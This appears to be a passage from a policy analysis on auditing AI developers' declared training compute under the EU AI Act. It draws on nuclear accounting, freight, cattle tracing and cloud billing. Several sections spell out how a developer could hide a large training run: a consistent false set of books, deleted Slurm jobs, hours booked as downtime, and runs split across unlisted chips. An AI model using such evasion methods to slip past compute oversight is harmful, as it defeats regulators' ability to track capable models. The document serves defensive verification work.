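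That leaves a wide band between a twofold and a tenfold gap. A developer with a run exactly like Llama 3.1 405B could file its true chip-hours but claim to have used only 3.9 trillion tokens. The parameter-based estimate would fall to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The true hardware-based estimate would be four times as high, so the filing would pass a test that flags only tenfold gaps. But the implied utilisation would be below 9%, less than half the bottom of the normal range. Checking the implied utilisation is therefore stricter than waiting for a tenfold gap, and it needs no extra data.

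Smaller lies remain hard to catch. A developer that recorded its utilisation as 30% when it was really 60% would halve its hardware-based estimate. If it also filed an honest parameter-based estimate, the two would differ by a factor of two, which is at the limit of what Erben and colleagues consider normal. Both utilisation figures are also believable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, measured an average of 558 × 10^12 FLOP per second on its H100s. That is 56% of the chip's theoretical peak, but the study also reports it as 70% of a lower maximum that the chip can achieve in practice. An auditor who sees only a percentage cannot tell which maximum the developer used.

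Using the peak for the wrong number format can cause an even larger error, because the H100's peak throughput is twice as high in 8-bit format as in 16-bit. The Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, but the developer still has to multiply by the peak for the format it used.

The Commission also lets developers use any estimation method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, but they must document their assumptions. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This tolerance is reasonable for a forecast made before training, when nobody knows how many chips will fail, but it seems generous for a completed run with job records and a final token count.

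A strict test would have the opposite problem of accusing honest developers, which one of the Commission's own examples shows could easily happen. Its guidelines estimate the compute of an unnamed "Model H", which has one billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100s, at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Model H is very likely Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, because its size and hours match the model card, which NVIDIA republishes. The card gives up to nine trillion training tokens. Six times one billion times nine trillion is 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twelfth of the Commission's figure, a gap that would count as evidence of non-compliance under the tenfold rule.

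The Commission had assumed 50% utilisation, whereas the published figures imply about 4%. Small models can use large chips inefficiently, and the hours may include work that the simple formula ignores. The test correctly flagged a figure that needs explaining, but nothing suggests that Meta misreported anything, and a poor assumption is a more likely explanation than a false record. A regulator should ask for measured utilisation before treating any gap as misconduct.

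### Operations run and operations needed

Some of the disagreement between honest estimates comes from recomputing activations, the intermediate values that the forward pass produces and the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard many of them and calculate them again during the backward pass.

If the software recalculates all the intermediate results of the forward pass, it performs that pass twice. The number of operations per parameter per token then rises from six to eight, a third more than the model strictly needs. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) estimates training time as roughly 8 × T × P / (n × X), where T is the number of tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of chips and X the speed each chip achieves. The paper takes this formula from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training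 software, and the eight appears to come from this recalculation.

Two engineers could therefore report different utilisation for the same cluster and both be right. One might count every operation the chips ran and get 52%, while the other counts only those the model needed and gets 39%. The second measure, which Meta reports, is called model FLOP utilisation. An auditor who uses the first measure alongside the factor of six in the parameter-based formula will find a gap of a third even if the developer has been honest.

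The difference also affects who has to notify. The Commission lets developers leave out recomputation done to save memory, so a developer whose model needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have run 1.07 × 10^25 on its chips and still be under the threshold. The rule is sensible because repeating a calculation does not make the model more capable. But a dishonest developer could use it to explain away up to a quarter of the operations in its logs, so an auditor should ask for the training settings that show whether recomputation was switched on. Meta reports that it did not use recomputation when training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, which made up most of the run, so recomputation explains little of the gap between 34.5% and 41%.

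### A false set of books

All of these checks catch a developer that falsifies one figure and leaves another alone. A more careful developer would change them together.

Take the Llama-sized run again, with 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million chip-hours. This time the developer divides both by four:

| | True record | False record |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Tokens | 15.6 trillion | 3.9 trillion |
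| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 7.71 million |
| Days on 16,384 chips | 78 | 20 |
| Implied utilisation | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Training compute | 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The false record puts the training run under the EU threshold and passes the concordance test. The developer keeps the parameter count unchanged because an inspector could check it against the finished model. To support the new totals, it removes three quarters of the jobs from the file, or assigns them to other projects, and renumbers the training steps. Every remaining job has a start and an end, no two jobs share a chip, and each one continues from the checkpoint before it. The remaining discrepancy is the 23 million chip-hours missing from the run's record, which an auditor can look for only with a record of the whole cluster.

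Small details in the logs offer only a little protection against falsification. Meta found that training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips. An invented log might lack that pattern, but a developer that cut whole days out of a genuine log would keep it, along with realistic failures and restarts.

Reporting more figures doesn't necessarily make errors easier to detect either. Meta's model card reports emissions of 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the largest Llama 3.1 model, 2,040 for the middle one and 420 for the smallest. Each is about 290 tonnes per million chip-hours, so Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the hours. If the hours were wrong, the emissions would be wrong in the same proportion, and the two would still agree.

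Editing the job records takes little skill. In the thread *sacct end time for failed jobs* (2019), an administrator described repairing broken records by hand so that they had "feasible start and end times", and Slurm accepted the changes. Someone with the same access could falsify a correct record in the same way.

Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's estimates would not detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies all the information the regulator compares. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, pair a data centre's registry of chip activity with outside checks on whether the registry is accurate. They propose, for example, that a verifier rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

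## Completeness: is anything missing from the report?

The 23 million chip-hours missing from the false record would show up in a comparison with the cluster's full capacity.

That comparison depends on two of the six conditions. The list of places and items (here clusters and chips) must be closed, and the quantity being tracked (here chip-hours) must stay the same between events.

### Three kinds of gap

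| Gap | On a cluster | In freight | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing event | A job has a start but no end | A truck leaves Barcelona and nobody reports its arrival | Pairing |
| Missing job | Someone deletes a job's start and end together | A load travels without any report | A total for the known chips |
| Missing chips | A job runs on a cluster that nobody listed | Goods pass through an unlisted warehouse | A total for all chips, listed or not |

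Pairing finds a missing event because the other half of the pair survives. In a log of 1,000 finished jobs, if one end is missing, the check reports one unmatched start. If someone deletes 50 jobs entirely, the log contains 950 perfect pairs and the check reports nothing, even though far more is missing. Slurm normally numbers jobs in sequence, so the deletions would leave gaps, but a developer that can delete jobs can also renumber the rest before filing.

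To find a missing job, an auditor needs a total from outside the log, such as the cluster's daily capacity, which revealed the broken record on the Edison supercomputer. Capacity doesn't help an auditor find missing chips, because a figure based on the developer's own list of chips leaves out the same chips as the log.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate the same two problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They start from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites and checks whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For AI, they divide completeness into a search for undeclared large uses of known clusters and a search for undeclared clusters. A developer with something to hide will hide it wherever the search is less likely to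 succeed, so a regulator gains little by perfecting one search and neglecting the other.

### Compute accounting step by step

Chip-hours are in one respect easier to track than cartons. Someone can lose, steal or repack a carton, but a chip on site supplies 24 chip-hours a day whether or not anyone uses them, and nobody can save unused hours for later. Chips are also more practical to track than other inputs to AI. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has many uses besides AI, and that datasets and algorithms take up so little physical space that they are hard to track.

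The balance that the records have to satisfy is:

capacity = declared work + idle time + downtime

An auditor can test it in five steps.

1. Count the chips at each site.
2. Multiply each chip by the hours it was there, and add up the results to get capacity.
3. Add up the chip-hours of every declared job.
4. Add idle time and downtime, with evidence for both.
5. Subtract the sum of steps 3 and 4 from capacity. The remainder is unexplained.

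The first two steps need evidence from someone other than the developer. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count chips on site by their unique identifiers, then install cameras to confirm that nobody adds or removes any. Arrival dates matter as much as chip counts, because a developer that reported 10,000 new chips as arriving 30 days later than they did would hide 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is just enough to train a model at the EU threshold. The logistics method applies directly here because the chips are freight and the carrier that delivered them has its own record of the date.

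Suppose an inspector has counted 100,000 H100s at one developer. Over 90 days, those chips supply 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| | Share of capacity | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 60% | 129.6 |
| Other declared jobs | 22% | 47.5 |
| Idle time | 7% | 15.1 |
| Downtime | 5% | 10.8 |
| Unexplained | 6% | 13.0 |
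| Capacity | 100% | 216.0 |

In most company accounts, a remainder of 6% would look tolerable. With a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, it comes to:

12.96 million × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly twice the EU threshold, which this developer could reach with 3.3% of its quarter.

A training run at the threshold also takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet's time, because the threshold is a fixed number of operations. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Those chips would supply 756 million chip-hours in one quarter, and a run at the EU threshold would use less than 1% of them. An auditor would have to account for over 99% of the fleet's time to rule out such a run.

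An auditor should also ask which chips the missing hours belong to, and whether those chips shared a fast network at the same time. Six per cent of capacity could mean 6,000 chips that are absent from the job records for the whole quarter, which would make a good training cluster. It could also mean about 86 minutes a day on every chip, scattered between jobs while the scheduler clears one and loads the next. Training a large model in such fragments would be very awkward.

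### Idle time and downtime

A developer could also delete a secret run from the log and enter its hours as maintenance, and the balance would still close perfectly. In the example, idle time and downtime total 26 million chip-hours, enough at 40% utilisation for 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Step 4 therefore needs independent evidence that the chips were doing nothing during those hours.

Power use is the obvious evidence to check, since chips cannot compute without electricity. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that supply power to each server, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A single meter for a whole site is cheap, but it also measures the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and each of these adds error. The most precise version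 puts a sensor on every chip, but doing this across the industry would require making and installing millions of sensors.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the evidence into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that all parties trust. This processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work, recording the input data, what was done with them and how many operations it took. Receipts from chips that worked on the same model would combine into one showing their total operations. The processor could also certify that a chip was idle or offline, so there would be a receipt for every hour of every chip's time.

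Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the design must avoid counting the same operations twice, and that a developer might smuggle in outside computation disguised as training data. They expect early versions to compromise on security. The receipts also cover only chips that have the enclosure, so a developer with older chips could run the secret work on those.

### From hours to operations

Chip-hours are conserved, as the third premise of the argument for transfer requires, but FLOP are not, because the amount of calculation done in a chip-hour varies. Baker and colleagues put utilisation at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. This gives developers a second way to cheat. A developer could declare a real training run, exaggerate how long it took, and use the spare hours for something else, and the job records would still account for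 every chip-hour.

One response is for the auditor to work out how long the declared run should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The auditor assumes high utilisation so that a developer gains nothing by pretending to be inefficient. Any hours beyond the calculated figure count as unexplained.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how this can count against an honest developer. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly achieve around 50% utilisation in training. At that rate, the model's 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP account for 21.3 million chip-hours. Meta reported 30.84 million, which leaves 9.5 million unexplained. At 50% utilisation, that is enough to train a second model of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold, although nothing suggests that Meta did so. If the auditor instead assumes 41%, the figure Meta reported for most of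 the run, the remainder falls to 4.9 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the threshold, so whether the developer passes depends on which utilisation rate the auditor assumes.

Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by estimating what a good engineering team could achieve on the same cluster. They also suggest that the verifier help slower developers reach that standard. Companies with trade secrets to protect seem unlikely to accept that help, but measured utilisation from similar clusters would at least narrow the range of estimates.

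An auditor can also estimate the number of operations from power readings, by multiplying a chip's power draw by the operations it performs per unit of energy and adding up the result over time. The energy per operation depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature, so the auditor needs a separate model for each kind of work. Recomputation also makes it harder to compare the estimate with the developer's declared total. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations could be innocent, or they could belong to another model. Baker and colleagues would fix the permitted ratio of operations performed to operations needed in advance. A ratio of one would be the easiest to audit, but it would ban recomputation and make training considerably less efficient.

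They also describe a trick that exploits differences between machines. Suppose server 1 can do 100 operations of work A or 200 of work B with the same power reading, while server 2 can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer claims to have run A on server 1 and B on server 2, for a total of 200 operations, but actually ran them the other way round and did 400. The auditor can counter this by rejecting any allocation of work that no efficient operator would choose.

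Another method compares the shape of the power readings, rather than their sum, with the pattern that the declared work should produce. An auditor could learn the pattern by running the same work on similar chips. But a developer might compress the work into fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern, and Baker and colleagues say this problem still needs research. They judge sensor-based accounting most suitable where a small undeclared fraction of compute doesn't matter much. Such a fraction does matter when the threshold is only 3% of one developer's quarterly compute.

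### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of the unexplained remainder for decades. They call it material unaccounted for, or MUF. The definition, which the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* takes from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock that someone physically measures at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300, ships 280 and measures 517 at the end, its MUF is 3 kilograms.

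Whether 3 kilograms is alarming depends on the form of the material. If a site handles separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem to investigate. If a plant handles powder or liquid, a non-zero MUF is normal, because no scale is exact and some material sticks to the pipes. The operator combines the measurement errors of all four terms into one uncertainty for the balance. Measurement error could explain a MUF of 3 kilograms if that uncertainty is 4 kilograms, but probably not if it is half a kilogram.

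Training compute belongs in both categories. Chips are items, and so are the hours a scheduler assigns, because software records them to the second. If the 6% gap in the example came from adding up scheduler records, measurement error could not explain it. Someone must have lost or deleted records, and the auditor should insist on finding out which.

Operations are more like powder, in that they are measured with some error. If the auditor derived the declared work from operations and an assumed utilisation, with a standard error of 5%, the uncertainty on 177 million chip-hours would be about 8.9 million. The unexplained 13 million would then be 1.5 standard errors. If errors are normally distributed, an honest developer would have a shortfall that large about once every 14 quarters, so it would hardly justify an accusation. But one standard error is equivalent to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the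 uncertainty could hide a run above the EU threshold. For a run at the threshold to equal two standard errors, the auditor would have to reduce the error on declared work to about 2%.

Errors in assumed utilisation are also unlikely to be random. If the auditor's model underestimates the utilisation a developer's software can achieve, it will do so every quarter, so averaging over a longer period will not remove the error. The developer may well know how large the error is.

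Uranium inspectors also have a remedy that compute auditors lack. When the IAEA gets an ambiguous result, it often measures a facility's whole stock again, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and costly. A compute auditor can recount the chips but cannot measure last quarter's chip-hours afterward, so the evidence exists only if someone metered the servers at the time.

### Showing that no large run took place

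A closed balance lets a developer support a claim that is otherwise very hard to prove, namely that it did not train a large model. The argument, which Scher and Thiergart and Petrie and colleagues both make, is that the remaining chip-hours are too few. The largest run that could be hidden on the listed chips is:

F = (capacity − verified other uses) × 3,600 × H × U

H is again the chip's peak speed, but U is now the highest plausible utilisation. If F is below the threshold, no run above the threshold took place on those chips in that period.

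For the developer with 13 million unexplained chip-hours, a U of 60% gives 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the balance cannot rule out a model above the EU threshold. It can rule out one above California's threshold of 10^26, provided that the other 94% of the hours went where the developer says. Even at the H100's full 8-bit speed, with no time lost, the unexplained hours would yield only 9.2 × 10^25 operations.

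Scher and Thiergart distinguish between showing what a chip did and showing what it could not have done. To show what a chip did, the developer has to let someone inspect its code or rerun part of the work. To rule out large training runs, the developer might instead divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but it can't exchange the large updates that training across thousands of chips requires. An inspector can check the cables without reading code or rerunning any work. However, newer training methods need less communication, so a limit that works this year may be too generous the next.

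The length of the period matters too, because a developer could hide 2% of its capacity each quarter, or about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, without exceeding the threshold in any single balance. After two quarters the secret model would have used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor therefore needs to carry the unexplained hours forward from one balance to the next.

### Chips that are not on the list

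These checks cover only the chips that the auditor knows about. The totals still balance when a whole cluster is missing from the list.

Researchers have measured the same failure in shipping. Many vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and public maps of activity at sea rely on these broadcasts. A vessel whose transmitter is switched off, or that never had one, is missing from the map, and its absence creates no inconsistency in the data. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo and colleagues (2024) looked for such vessels in coastal waters around the world by trying to match 23.1 million vessel detections, from satellite radar images taken between 2017 and 2021, with AIS positions.

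About three quarters of industrial fishing activity (72% to 76%) had no match in public tracking, compared with 21% to 30% of the activity of other vessels, including cargo ships and tankers. Carriers' own reporting is therefore far from complete. Before the study, the researchers already suspected that their maps omitted a great deal, but Paolo said in Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024) that they didn't know "how much and where".

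A standard correction to the broadcasts would not have solved this, because the missing share varies widely from place to place. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, found that vessels without AIS accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. Public data had also suggested similar amounts of fishing in Asia and Europe, but radar showed that seven of every ten fishing vessels were in Asia, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden*. It adds that the law does not require every boat to broadcast, so an unmatched vessel isn't necessarily breaking any rule. An unlisted cluster in the EU wouldn't necessarily be breaking one either, because the articles on large models contain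 no duty to register clusters.

Radar worked because a metal hull stands out against open water. A cluster is inside a building, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish a data centre full of AI chips from an ordinary one. The images may not even distinguish it from other industrial buildings, although cooling equipment can be a clue.

Energy use is a better signal for the largest sites than for small ones. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so such a site would not stand out. Yet at 40% utilisation it would reach the EU threshold in about 59 days. It would also have had only a twentieth of the computing capacity at which the revoked American order required clusters to be reported. Energy use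 is also becoming a weaker signal, because the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After two years of that trend, the same computation would need less than 2.5 megawatts.

Larger runs could be spread over many such sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a run split across 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and think a government could accept the extra cost even if it came to 30%. Their main concern is states that break treaties. A company would find it harder to hide a run this way, since it needs landlords, power contracts and staff who keep quiet. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation.

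Erben and colleagues suggest finding clusters under the AI Act with a map that combines public announcements, compulsory disclosure and chip vendors' reports of large sales. They also suggest that cloud companies identify customers who rent a lot of compute. The task is manageable because few companies own clusters large enough for such training runs, and the clusters are fairly concentrated geographically, though mostly outside the EU. Erben and colleagues would use satellite and energy monitoring only as a last resort, for companies already suspected of persistent false reporting.

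Sales records seem the most promising of these sources because they allow another balance, counted in chips instead of hours. Chips sold, minus chips scrapped, should equal the chips that inspectors can locate. By the IAEA's standard for separate items, the difference should be zero. Scher and Thiergart favour this approach partly because fewer than twenty factories make the relevant chips, so an authority could start its count there. It would then need custody records that track each chip through every resale.

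In practice, many chips would be unaccounted for when reporting began. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. A hidden site with 5,000 of them would hold about 0.3% of that year's shipments, so the records would have to be extremely accurate for inspectors to notice that those chips were missing. Chips sold before any register existed would be especially hard to account for, because inspectors would have to trace them through owners who had no duty to track them. New sales are much easier to cover, and older chips matter less each year as they wear out and newer ones outperform them.

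Inspectors should also look for undeclared chips inside buildings they already know about. The IAEA examines the design of nuclear facilities, including during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres. Without such a check, a developer could report 100,000 chips at an address and keep another 5,000 in a hidden room there.

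Regulators might also estimate a finished model's training compute from its test results, as Erben and colleagues suggest, and question the developer when a model performs too well for its declared compute. This requires no list of chips, but regulators would need access to the model, and a developer may keep its best one for internal use. Improvements in training methods also make the estimate less reliable. Scher and Thiergart cite research finding that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, so a developer that declares a small run and gets a strong score could be reporting honestly.

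A careful developer could also divide a secret run between listed and unlisted chips. The developer in the worked example could reach the EU threshold by taking 3.5 million chip-hours from its known fleet and another 3.5 million from 2,500 unlisted chips running for 59 days. Neither part alone would exceed the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each search at half the legal figure, which would cover this case. The balance on the known fleet would then have to account for all but 1.6% of its capacity.

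## Independence: does a second party report the same event?

A balance that accounts for 98.4% of a fleet's capacity proves little if the developer wrote every entry in it. In freight, by contrast, a second party with different interests usually records the same event as the company.

### Opposed interests and shared ones

Suppose the Milan warehouse packs 390 cartons but reports 400, and bills Zaragoza for 400 at €50 each. Milan gains €500 and Zaragoza loses €500, so Zaragoza has a good reason to count the cartons. To get a false receipt, Milan would have to pay Zaragoza at least €500, its entire gain. The carrier may want to count too, because if its driver signs for 400 cartons and delivers 390, it could be liable for the other ten.

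If one company owns both warehouses, a gain at Milan and a matching loss at Zaragoza cancel out in the company's accounts. Nobody at Zaragoza loses anything by confirming 400 cartons, and the owner can tell the staff there to confirm them.

Separate owners can also agree on a lie at someone else's expense. Suppose the cartons hold vodka, with €60 of unpaid excise duty on each. The sender and the recipient still have opposite interests in the price, but they can both report that 400 cartons reached an authorised warehouse abroad, sell them untaxed at home, and share the €24,000 of evaded duty.

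In the 1990s, British customs officers dealt with outward diversion fraud. Spirits left bonded warehouses untaxed, supposedly for warehouses elsewhere in the EU, but gangs sold them in Britain. Under the paper system of the time, the recipient had to return a stamped copy of the document that travelled with the goods. The gangs supplied copies with false stamps, so every departure had a matching arrival on paper. The EU's present electronic system makes forged stamps useless, but an authorised warehouse that takes part in the fraud can still confirm a load it never received.

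A cloud company and its customer have opposite interests in the size of the bill, so each will notice if the other misstates the hours. But both may benefit if a model's reported compute stays below the regulator's threshold. In that respect, training compute is more like the vodka than ordinary cartons.

### What paired logs can guarantee

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) worked out precisely what a system of paired records can detect. They designed their software, PeerReview, for networks of computers owned by organisations with no reason to trust one another.

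Before one computer sends a message, it records the message in its own log and attaches a signed statement that commits it to that entry and all earlier ones. The recipient checks the signature, logs the message with the sender's statement, and returns a signed acknowledgement that commits it in the same way. Each side then has proof that the other logged the message. If no acknowledgement comes, the sender forwards the message to the recipient's witnesses, other computers assigned to check the recipient. They mark the recipient as suspected until it responds. The witnesses also periodically fetch the recipient's log and replay it on a reference copy of the software to check whether the same inputs produce the recorded outputs.

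The guarantee has two parts. First, if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct computer, even through a chain of messages, every correct computer will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of those responsible. Second, no correct computer ever exposes another correct one.

Two of the paper's examples apply directly to AI developers. In both, each computer has 10 units of storage to lend. In one, a computer promises 8 units to one customer and 5 to another. Each promise looks fine to the customer who receives it, and the customers discover the problem only if they compare the promises and find that they total 13 units. A developer could likewise tell one regulator that a cluster spent March answering users' questions and another that it was down for repairs, and each regulator's file would be consistent.

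In the other example, a computer asks another for more storage without giving back what it already holds. The lender detects the violation but does not report it, and the messages it sends to all the others are correct in themselves, so none of them can expose the first computer. Haeberlen and colleagues call the lender a faulty accomplice.

When a job starts and ends inside one company, every party that could report it belongs to that company and could collude in a false report. Meta could install PeerReview on the scheduler and all 2,048 servers of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, which would produce 2,049 logs that can be checked against one another. This would help Meta find a broken server or an intruder, but it would not help an auditor catch a false account by Meta, because Meta controls all the signing keys.

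Haeberlen and colleagues argue that a fault no correct computer can observe has little practical relevance, since the faulty computers appear to behave correctly. This is reasonable for shared storage but not for the AI Act. A secret training run may affect nobody outside the company until the developer uses the model, and the Act requires notice before then.

PeerReview also needs at least one correct party among the computer and its witnesses. If each witness has a probability *q* of being dishonest, and they act independently, the chance that all *n* of them are dishonest is *q*^n. To keep that chance below *P*, an auditor needs:

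n ≥ ln P / ln q

If *q* is 20% and *P* is 0.1%, five witnesses are needed. But if the five are subsidiaries of one company, they will probably all lie or all tell the truth, so the chance that all five lie rises to about 20%. Adding more logs from the same owner barely reduces that chance.

### Nuclear shipments

The IAEA also matches departures with arrivals. The United States exports nuclear material on condition that the recipient does not use it for military purposes, and *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* describes prompt confirmation of receipt as a key safeguard. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) states that the IAEA received reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 were transfers within or between countries. Its software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only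 25% of the foreign ones, so staff had to handle the rest.

The same national authority submits both halves of a domestic transfer and can reconcile them before the IAEA sees either. Two authorities report a foreign transfer, and they may use different batch names or report at different times. The lower figure for foreign transfers is at least partly a result of this, so it doesn't show that domestic reports are more trustworthy.

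Most of the causes of mismatches that Gilligan and colleagues discuss are innocent. In one of their practice cases, a ship breaks down and returns to port after the exporting country has reported the export. In another, an export report gives the code of a foreign facility that has since closed. Countries with nuclear weapons report some transfers voluntarily, so the sender may file a report when the recipient does not. Some mismatches have gone unresolved for years or decades, but a regulator checking a training run of two to four months would want an answer before the developer releases the model.

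The main advice to recipients is to report the sender's batch name and quantities, and to submit any corrections afterwards. This makes matching by software much easier, but the first match is no evidence about the quantity, because the recipient has copied the figure. Only the later correction, or its absence, depends on what the recipient measured. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further for special nuclear material from abroad, requiring the American company that receives it to fill in both the supplier's and the receiver's parts of the form. An independent record would then have to come from the exporting country.

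An auditor of training compute could easily mistake a copied figure for independent confirmation. If a cloud company looks up the chip-hours its customer declared and sends the regulator the same number, the two reports will match even if the number is wrong. The regulator should collect the cloud company's figure before that company has seen the developer's.

### Cattle

Cattle databases give a better idea of how often two honest reporters disagree. In Sweden, the seller and the buyer of a cow must each report the sale within seven days. In *Spatial and temporal investigations of reported movements, births and deaths of cattle* (2009), Nöremark, Håkansson and colleagues tried to pair every sale and purchase report from July 2005 to June 2006.

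| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 414,246 | 80.3% |
| Match except for the date | 71,158 | 13.8% |
| Match except for the farm, or the farm and the date | 10,134 | 2.0% |
| No match, but consistent with where the animal was | 14,434 | 2.8% |
| Duplicates, contradictions and reports of other events | 2,634 | 0.5% |
| Unexplained | 2,975 | 0.6% |

Almost a fifth of the reports failed a strict test, but only 0.6% remained unexplained after further investigation. An inspector who treated every mismatch as suspicious would have had about 100,000 reports to follow up. The researchers, however, were studying how disease spreads and could assume good faith when two dates differed, which a tax inspector might not be able to do. Farmers also paid a fee for each movement they reported, which gave the buyer and the seller a small shared reason not to report a sale. If neither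 reports it, there is no mismatch to find.

For pig movements in Sweden, by contrast, only the farmer who received the pigs filed a report, and it covered a group of animals without identifying any of them. Nöremark and colleagues had no second report to compare it with, so they found no mismatches. Counting mismatches would therefore make the pig database look like the better of the two, although nobody had checked its records. Under the AI Act, likewise, only the developer reports the compute figure, so there is no second report to check it against.

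In England, the problem was too many reports, since the seller, the market and the buyer each had to notify the Cattle Tracing System. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minute* records about 1.2 million anomalies still uncorrected. Defra's *Animal History Movement Problems* lists the usual causes, such as a missing report or a wrong farm number. The National Audit Office's *Identifying and Tracking Livestock in England* (2003) estimated that inaccurate data and paper forms cost the government at least £15 million a year.

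A parliamentary committee proposed making markets responsible for all the reports on animals that passed through them, which would reduce the anomalies and save about £1 million a year in postage. This has some merit because a market is a separate business from both farms and usually keeps good records. But some of the anomalies would disappear only because no second party would file a report that could conflict with the first. The same applies to the service that England planned to introduce in summer 2026, which offers farmers "combined on-and-off movement reporting", according to Livestock Information Ltd's *Cattle movement reporting*. If one farmer files both the departure and the arrival, the records will be more consistent, but they will no longer contain a second party's account of the movement.

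Authorities have often been least strict about movements within one business. The National Audit Office recommended a review of the exemption that let "linked holdings" move cattle without reporting it. *Assessing the impact of mitigation measures on cattle movement patterns in Austria* notes that Austrian records from before 2010 leave out movements between farms with the same owner, and that later records include them only if the farms are in different municipalities. Such gaps matter for disease control because cattle can spread infection between farms even when the farms have the same owner. They would matter far more for training compute, because a job usually begins and ends with the same owner.

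### What a cloud provider can see

The company that rents out the chips is the most promising second reporter for training compute. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six providers about the data they collect.

| Data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
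|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, payment card | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it down |
| Server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

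If the developer with the false set of books described earlier had rented its chips, the provider's invoices would show the 23 million chip-hours it left out. The developer could still say it used those hours for other models or for answering users' questions, and the invoices wouldn't show whether that was true.

The total compute a customer rents, which Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, also limits the size of any single run, as the capacity of a known fleet does. This limit is often enough to show that a small customer stayed below the EU threshold at that provider. For example, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days cannot exceed about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP even at 60% utilisation, so an auditor can rule out a larger run there without knowing what the customer did.

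For larger customers, the provider has to work out what kind of job was running. A large training run tends to keep its chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little to the outside. Heim and colleagues cite software that told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy after training on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They point out that researchers mostly ran the jobs in such datasets themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a commercial cluster, and that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a provider has 400 large jobs a year, one of them a concealed training run, and its software is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. The software will probably catch the concealed run, but it will also wrongly flag about 20 other jobs.

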